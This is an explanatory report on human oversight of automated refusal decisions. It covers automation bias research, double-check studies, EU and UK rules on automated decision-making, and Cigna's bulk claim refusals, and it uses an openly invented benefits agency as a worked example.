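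### Choosing the threshold for both together

The threshold that works best for an AI system alone may be wrong once an official has to review its flags. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, made this argument about control rooms and cockpits, where an automatic alarm prompts a person to investigate. They modelled the alarm and the person as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. How well the pair performed depended heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring. The overall result was not best at the setting designers usually chose, which gave the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. They concluded that adjusting the alarm to the person's workload could bring large gains.

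The invented agency shows how this can happen. At the stricter setting described earlier, its system raises 300 right flags and 285 wrongful ones. Suppose the officials have time to assess 500 files properly and sign the rest unread:

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,350 | 585 |
| Deferral rate | 63% | 15% |
| Right refusals | 370 | 249 |
| Wrongful refusals | 633 | 66 |

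The stricter threshold reduces the system's wrongful flags by 70%. Wrongful refusals by the system and the officials together fall by 90%, because there are fewer bad flags and officials have time to read most of the files. The stricter threshold also results in 121 fewer correct refusals.

With enough staff to assess every file, the choice between thresholds is closer. The original threshold would lead to 80 more correct refusals than the stricter one, but also about 66 more wrongful ones. Both comparisons assume that officials uphold the same share of correct flags, and the same share of wrongful flags, at either threshold. This is optimistic, because the eligible claims that are still flagged at a stricter threshold probably look more suspicious.

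A shadow run cannot measure the deferral rate, so the agency needs to try more than one threshold in the pilot, with officials working at the pace live use will require.

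## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs

When officials approve nearly every flag in a pilot, the agency still has to find out why. They may be approving flags without reading them, or the flags may be right.

### Rubber-stamp approval and justified agreement

*Rubber-stamp approval* means that an official co-signs without making a judgement that could have come out differently. The term describes how the official decided, regardless of whether the decision was correct. An official who signs a decision against a claimant without opening the file has rubber-stamped it, even if the claimant turns out to be ineligible, whereas one who reads the file, calls the employer and still reaches the wrong answer has made an ordinary mistake.

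A high approval rate is sometimes appropriate. Suppose a system raises 1,000 flags and 990 of them are correct. An official who never made a mistake would approve 99% of them. An official who rejected ten files at random and signed the rest unread would also approve 99%, but she would probably catch none of the ten wrongful flags.

Separating the two kinds of approval requires knowing which flags were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is hard for some decisions because people disagree about the right answer. A company that sells a hiring system and the employer that uses it may have different ideas of fairness, so a reviewer who departs from one may be following the other. In benefit decisions, an income limit gives a clear answer once the income is known, but two careful officials may disagree about whether two people live together as a couple.

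Researchers sometimes confuse agreement with bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI recommendation. By that measure, someone who always agreed with a system that was always right would get the highest possible bias score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee radiologists read breast images, uses a better measure, counting only the answers that matched a wrong AI suggestion.

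Even the better measure can overstate the problem, because some people would have made the same mistake without any advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers reported some degree of suspicion in 23 of 30 readings with the marks and 11 of 30 without them. The false alarms therefore account for a net increase of 12 suspicious readings, about half of the 23.

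*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists changed their assessments when they saw AI output after reading a mammogram. Some who changed their classification said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A reviewer who looks at the image again is still judging it, but merely feeling surer does not improve the review.

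### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, where it took two forms. A pilot makes an error of commission by acting on a false warning despite normal readings on the other instruments, and an error of omission by missing a fault because no warning appeared. An official who approves a system's wrongful flag makes an error of commission.

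In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced the problem to limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes the review as finding that people skip their own check especially often when they have a lot to keep track of.

One of the clearest experiments is on mammography. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

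| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy after correct and wrong suggestions. They don't show how often the radiologists would have been right on their own, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. The system also made errors far more often than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, and the researchers had arranged for its first suggestions to be correct. Still, the radiologists were professionals doing a familiar task with the image in front of them, and even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

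Experience seems to help, though the experiments disagree about how much. In the aneurysm study, very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable with the false alarms and 19 of 30 without them. Very few people produced these readings, so they are weak evidence that experts are immune. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

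Outside medicine, people can be much less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. People could often see the mistake on these items, but an official with a contradictory 60-page file may not be able to.

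*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave tasks to people who had no stake or expertise in them, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs where workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions found weaker effects. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly. That explanation does not fit Dratsch's radiologists very well, but it might fit an official whose manager measures only how many files she closes.

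The effect is less clear when a language model writes the recommendation. Many researchers expect fluent explanations to make wrong advice more convincing, because the text can sound more certain than the evidence justifies. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related study in which people wrote with help from a chatbot, and both their text and their opinions moved towards the views it suggested. If an official asks a model to draft the reasons for a refusal before she has decided, the draft may persuade her.

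### Following advice selectively

Whether a reviewer questions or accepts an output may also depend on whom the decision concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands with predictions about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. They found no sign that participants followed an algorithm more than a human expert. In their second experiment, however, participants were more willing to accept advice that matched a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform badly. This effect did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person.

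Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern in their third experiment, with more than 1,300 civil servants. They ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere or for the same officials ten years later.

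*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist an AI system that discriminated. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each person would do. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men and Germans.

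Next, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. One group had no AI, one saw the fair model's recommendations and one saw the generic model's. The researchers paid participants according to how well an applicant they chose had done. They told the group with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

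Participants were no less likely to follow the discriminatory generic model than the fair one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and when they used the generic model they preferred men. They also chose Italian applicants less often when they saw the generic model's recommendations.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, because participants followed the AI so little. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Most would have earned more by following either system every time.

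Such weak influence was enough to reverse which gender the participants favoured. If a benefits agency saw its officials agree with the AI output in only 55 of 100 cases, it might conclude that they were thinking for themselves. It would find the discrimination only by comparing outcomes for different groups of claimants.

### Reasons that have little to do with bias

An official may also sign a wrongful flag because signing is quicker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. On many approval screens, agreeing takes one click while disagreeing requires a written explanation. Even if both took equal effort, proper review would take time. Child protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, spent an average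 of about 12 minutes on each report they discussed. At that pace, the invented agency's 1,350 flags would take about 270 hours.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search for a target object in images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Many reading experiments include far more positive cases than ordinary work does. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for instance, half of the mammograms came from women with cancer. If the same effect applies to case files, officials will catch a smaller share of wrongful flags as the system improves. Claimants could still be much better off, because missing 30% of ten wrongful flags does less damage than missing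 7% of 950.

Sometimes the official has nothing that could reveal the error, as in the earlier example of wages that an employer reported twice. This is not automation bias, which requires contrary evidence to be available. She may also not know how her past decisions turned out. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after the hiring and lending experiment complained that they never got this feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. But feedback may not be enough. In an experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

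An official can also have good personal reasons to sign a flag that she suspects is wrong. Suppose that wrongly dropping a correct flag costs her *k*, perhaps in criticism from her manager, and that upholding a wrongful flag costs her *m*. If she thinks the flag is wrong with probability *q*, rejecting it is better for her only when

*q* × *m* > (1 − *q*) × *k*, which means *q* > *k* / (*k* + *m*)

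If the agency treats approving a wrong flag and rejecting a correct one as equally serious, an official should reject any flag that is more likely wrong than right. If it penalizes her nine times as heavily for rejecting a correct flag, she should reject one only when she is more than 90% sure it is wrong. In the invented agency, 70% of flags are wrong, so under this penalty an official who knew nothing else about a file would approve the flag despite knowing it was probably wrong.

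Officials worry about how an override will look. In one Douglas County meeting, caseworkers who had decided against an investigation feared that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score". Participants in the EU experiment said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

### What happens when a second person checks

Research on pairs of people gives little reason to expect that requiring a second signature will do much to guard against careless officials, at least when both signers look at the same thing in the same way.

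Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a flight simulation with an imperfect automated aid. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid had not announced, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Training that explained automation bias made both crews and individuals less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not reduce how often they missed unannounced events.

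A partner may even make each person less careful. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people supervise an automated process either alone or with a partner doing the same job. Those with a partner checked the automation less often and detected fewer of its failures. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort when sharing responsibility for a result. Requiring two signatures can therefore protect claimants less than requiring one. If a single official would defer on half of the invented agency's flags, but each of two officials would defer on three quarters, adding the second official raises wrongful refusals from about 520 to about 570.

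Double checks may also fail because the second checker is not independent of the first. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses of medicine. Hospital rules required two nurses to check about 3,600 of these. The nurses nearly always complied, but in more than nine out of ten checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Only about 1% of the required checks were independent. Among doses that required a double check, errors were not significantly less common when nurses had done one. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, but nurses who volunteer for a check may be more careful in other ways.

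Like the second nurse, an official who sees the system's flag before she opens the file already knows the answer she is supposed to confirm. She may also assume that the system has checked the facts.

### Child protection workers who did not follow the score

In two studies of American child protection offices, staff who decided whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect resisted machine output much more than participants in the mammography experiment did. An investigation can protect a child, but it is also an adverse decision for a family that has done nothing wrong.

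The first concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county uses for reports of child abuse rather than for rental assistance. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will enter care is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a call worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval. After the tool went live in August 2016, the county discovered that a fault had made some database queries return zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The fault let them study how workers respond to wrong scores, which nobody could ethically have tested by planting errors in real reports.

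Workers often disregarded scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. They chose to investigate cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. The county's overall rate was about 45%, although the mislabelled cases may have been riskier than average. For overestimated scores below the highest band, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign of correction. Overestimates are the errors that resemble wrongful flags, so the study is less reassuring about dual control over refusals than its title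 suggests.

"Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model would have produced with the correct data, and that score could also be a mistaken prediction. Later investigations suggest that the workers had noticed something real. When they investigated cases with an underestimated score of 11 to 15, more than half of the families later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

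In the second study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County in which teams of staff discussed 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score from 1 to 20. These teams discussed the report and reached a view before opening the score.

The score changed only two decisions. In both cases the team had planned to close the report but decided to act after seeing a high score. Otherwise, when the score surprised them, caseworkers looked for reasons why it might be wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history or could not take the current report into account. They were right about the current report, since the tool used only historical records. Some of their other guesses were wrong. For example, they expected parents' criminal records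 to raise the score, but the tool did not use them.

Caseworkers were far less critical of the score when it agreed with them. Eiermann and colleagues did not observe anyone questioning a score that supported the team's view. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." Under dual control, this kind of agreement lets a refusal through.

The study cannot show whether the caseworkers were right to stick to their decisions, because it did not establish the correct answer for each report. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that a score ten points higher was associated with nearly twice the odds of an investigation. The staff also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful to give reasons.

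Scores have had more influence in other counties. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors could see a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which suggests that the extra attention went to families who needed it. So whether an official changes a decision because of a score is not enough to show whether they are biased or exercising good judgement.

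### What may explain the difference

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that call workers could listen to the caller and open the family's original records, which were often correct even when the tool had read them as zero. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and a newer employee who had always worked with the score might not have noticed the mistake. Experience can also affect how workers act on a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that senior hotline workers were far more likely than junior ones to order an investigation at the same score.

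But access to evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because Dratsch's radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and many were highly experienced. The form of the advice may matter more. The radiologists saw a suggested category, which was the answer they had to give, so they could adopt it without further thought. A caseworker who sees a score of 12 out of 20 still has to decide whether to investigate. One in Douglas County called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what to do with it. In Allegheny, the mandatory label came closest to a direct instruction. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. A benefits flag that means "refuse" is more like the label or the suggested category than like a score.

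The order of the steps probably matters too. The Douglas County teams had already committed to a view in front of colleagues when they opened the score, so changing course would have meant admitting that a number had persuaded them. That makes a team less likely to follow the score, whether it is right or wrong. Order does not explain the results in Allegheny, where workers did not have to record a decision before seeing the score.

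Researchers also disagree about whether automation bias depends on the type of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most evidence of it comes from diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, and that people tend to distrust algorithms that predict human behaviour. But most of the studies in which the 2025 survey found automation bias involved predictions, and the survey argues that people rely on the machine because predicting is hard. The two groups of studies also differ in many other ways, so the type of task may not explain their different results.

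There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations, because the studies differed in several ways at once. The Allegheny workers and the radiologists had different training and caseloads, saw output in different formats and faced different kinds of error. An agency therefore cannot assume that its officials will resist wrongful flags just because the social workers resisted misleading scores.

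### Whether people and AI systems do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and appeared mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reaches a similar conclusion from the wider research and adds that reviewers sometimes introduce errors into AI outputs that were accurate or fair.

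The average combines two opposite effects. Adding the AI system tended to improve results when people were better than it on their own, but adding people tended to make results worse when the system was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising wrong advice. If so, reviewers are least able to correct a system when it outperforms them, even though its remaining errors still harm people.

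These results do not settle whether an agency should require a co-signature. In most such experiments, a person receives advice and then decides freely, whereas under dual control she can only approve or block a refusal that the system supports. The experiments also tend to measure overall accuracy. If only one flag in a hundred were wrongful, the careful official from the earlier example would lower overall accuracy by dropping far more correct flags than wrongful ones, but most wrongly flagged claimants would keep their benefits because of her.

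## When the law counts a signature as a human decision

Under EU data protection law, a benefits agency may be making automated decisions even if its officials sign every refusal. If an official contributes nothing of her own to a refusal, it counts as an automated decision despite her signature, and stricter rules apply.

### What depends on the answer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect. The article allows these decisions only when a contract with the person makes them necessary, when EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or when the person explicitly consents.

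To automate refusals, a benefits agency realistically needs a law that authorises them, because it has no contract with its claimants and someone who needs the money can hardly refuse consent freely. Suppose the invented agency has no such law. If its officials assess each flagged file, their refusals are human decisions and Article 22 does not apply, but if they sign the files unread, the same refusals breach Article 22, including the 400 against people who are ineligible.

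Human review can also come after an automated decision. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 entitles the person to give their point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. This later review is a remedy and does not turn the original decision into a human one.

The rule gives agencies a reason to exaggerate their officials' role in decisions, because claimants lose the protections of Article 22 when the decision to refuse them counts as human. The US memorandum M-25-21 avoids this problem by applying whether or not a person oversees the decision.

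### What makes human involvement meaningful

European data protection authorities set the basic standard in guidelines revised in 2018. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automated profiles without real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, has consistently taken the same view, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026).

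Authority means that the official can change the outcome in practice. If her supervisor reverses her nearly every time she rejects a flag, she has little authority, even if her job description grants it. To be competent, she must know the eligibility rules and the system's weaknesses. She also needs access to the evidence, because she cannot consider all the relevant data if she sees only a score and a one-page summary. In the earlier example of duplicated wages, she would need a payslip to notice the mistake.

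Her review also has to come early enough. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. If the agency freezes payments as soon as the system flags a claim, the freeze may itself be a solely automated decision, even if an official later studies the file carefully and refuses the claim.

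Finally, the reviewer has to actually consider the case, which is the hardest point to prove. An agency can document her authority with a job description, her competence with training records, and her access and timing with computer logs, but none of these shows that she thought about the file. A court usually has to infer that from how the organisation handled its cases.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay, the EU Court of Justice considered how much weight a score can carry. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

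The court rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal of a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's final step counted, SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, leaving a gap in the applicant's legal protection.

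The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The ruling concerned two separate companies, but the same reasoning plausibly applies within a single agency where one department produces flags and another signs refusals.

The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In the invented agency, officials who defer on nine files in ten uphold 93% of the flags, which looks much like the lending pattern in SCHUFA. But careful officials would also uphold about 93% if that share of the flags were correct, so a court would do better to ask what the officials examined besides the flag, and whether that material had ever led them to reject one.

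In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A claimant who suspects that an official only signed what the system produced could use such an explanation as evidence, but she first has to show that the decision was automated, or persuade a court to examine whether it was.

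### Two employees at Uber

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on human review in April 2023. Uber had shut drivers in Britain and Portugal out of their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said a specialist team had investigated each case and two employees had to agree before it permanently closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

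The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court therefore treated the decisions as automated and ordered Uber to explain them.

Uber's arrangement sounds stricter than ordinary dual control because it required a signal from the software and the agreement of two people. It failed because Uber could not prove how those two people reached their decisions. An agency that cannot show how its officials review flags runs the same risk, even if most of them do it well.

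The ruling did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Even a driver who has committed fraud has a right to a decision that a person has properly considered.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording matters even if, as supporters of the change could argue, the exceptions stayed much the same, because a court that reads Article 22 as a prohibition has a reason to interpret the exceptions narrowly.

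Member states seem to have resisted the restructuring. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to remove the restructuring. A later draft from May (Council of the EU, 2026) again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But it kept a clarification that, for contracts, an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

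This clarification would help lenders and private insurers more than benefits agencies, because it concerns only the exception for contracts. It also leaves open how much an official must do for a decision to count as human.

Article 22 has not changed so far. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own. The summary in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not list Article 22 among the changes.

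### The UK standard

The UK has already rewritten its version of the article. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". This puts into statute roughly what the European guidelines said. Anyone assessing this involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. The Act sets no threshold for how much reliance on profiling is too much.

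The part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, applies similar rules to the police. A police decision counts as significant only if it adversely affects the person, whereas the general rules also cover decisions in a person's favour.

The Act now lets organisations make most significant decisions without human involvement, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA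 world*.

The Act keeps stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A refusal of a disability benefit can therefore still be unlawful if the official signed it without meaningful review. If the benefit depends on income alone, the only consequence may be that the agency owes the claimant the four safeguards. A claimant unaware that the official had not meaningfully reviewed the case would probably not know to ask for them.

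Ministers can also make regulations defining what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of cases. They could use this power to rule out bulk approvals or to declare a brief check sufficient.

The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says the regulator expects to finish the guidance later in 2026 and must then write a statutory code of practice. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This is unsurprising, because the phrase appeared only in guidance until this year, and neither the Act nor the European guidelines set a minimum review time or a test that a reviewer must pass.

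### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

This duty is weaker than a duty to prevent automation bias. A provider could arguably meet it with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual. Awareness may help. Training about automation bias helped people in Skitka's flight simulation resist wrong instructions, although they did not have a queue of 1,350 files to get through.

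Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. DLA Piper adds that some must describe their oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using it. Both the AI Act and data protection law therefore require competence and authority. However, if the official's review is excellent, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, while the AI Act still applies to a high-risk system.

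Article 14(5) comes closest to a legal two-person rule. It covers systems that identify people remotely by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article does not cover systems that only check whether someone is the person they claim to be, such as passport gates.

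artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* explains how lightly an organisation may apply the rule. The two people can work for different organisations, and one of them can be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically in its logs. Neither the article nor the recital states whether the second person may know the first one's answer. If she does, the check could easily resemble the nurses' double checks in Westbrook's study, almost none of which were independent.

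The rule also has a large exception. The article, as quoted in Bluenote Logic's *Human oversight*, waives the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception needs a basis in law, so a police force cannot grant it to itself. But in these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Governments can argue that officers sometimes have only seconds to act and no colleague nearby. That is a good argument for exempting a patrol looking for an armed suspect, but not a visa office that takes weeks to decide.

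These duties do not apply yet. Articles 14 and 26 are delayed until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, including those for benefits, visas and biometric identification. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, as 2 August 2028. The Act's 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. For at least the next year, a claimant in the EU challenging a rubber-stamped refusal must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

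### Cigna's bulk refusals

Health insurance in the United States provides the fullest test of a signature requirement, because insurers have long needed doctors to approve refusals on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a program called PxDx to compare the code for each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. When the two did not match, the program sent the claim to a company doctor for refusal.

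According to internal records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said staff could submit 50 refusals in about ten seconds and did not open the patients' files. At 1.2 seconds each, an official could sign all 1,350 of the invented agency's flags in 27 minutes.

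Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx checked the codes for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, that doctors had used it to speed up payment, and that patients had already received the care, so nobody went without treatment because of a refusal. It also said the program was simple sorting technology and did not use AI.

This reply is partly reasonable. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor may not need a patient's whole history to see that the code is wrong. But then her signature adds nothing to the program's check, and the company should not present the refusal as a medical judgement. The refusal is also an adverse decision, even though the treatment is over, because the patient still has to pay the bill.

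The 1.2-second average does not show how long doctors spent on any particular claim. They may have examined some claims for minutes and approved thousands of others in batches. But if a proper review took two minutes, doctors could have given one to at most 1% of the claims, and only by spending no time on the rest.

Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve claims, were presumably competent to do so as licensed physicians, and signed before refusals took effect. Their signatures would all have satisfied a rule that required only these three things. But the reporting raised doubts about whether the doctors looked at the evidence and considered it.

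In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, the insurer's own doctor, and that a program had made it instead. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked or whether the company had broken the law.

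### California and Arizona

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, responds to this kind of review. It covers insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to judge whether care is medically necessary. An insurer therefore cannot avoid the law by showing that its program is too simple to count as AI. The tool may not refuse, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issue may do so.

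The law also requires this person to review the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds cannot have done so. The tool must also use information about the individual patient and may not rely only on data about a group.

Arizona's HB 2175, which applies from July 2026, focuses on the person who signs. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance approval on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the refusal individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include software.

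"Individually" appears to rule out batch approvals. The meaning of "solely" is less clear, as it is in the GDPR. A medical director who reads the program's recommendation and glances at one page of the record has relied on something besides the recommendation, so the insurer could argue that she complied. The requirement of independent judgement gives a patient a better argument against her, but the patient would need to know how she spent her time.

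State laws also leave out many people. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating such plans as insurance. State insurance laws do not govern traditional Medicare either.

### The clinician in WISeR

In traditional Medicare, refusals under WISeR therefore depend on CMS's own co-signature rule, even in Arizona, one of the programme's six states. The licensed clinician who confirms a refusal must have relevant expertise. After a refusal, the patient's doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence or discuss it with a clinician at the company. This improves on PxDx in one important way, because the check normally comes before treatment and the requesting doctor can supply what is missing. But a wrong refusal can do more damage, since the patient may go without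 the operation.

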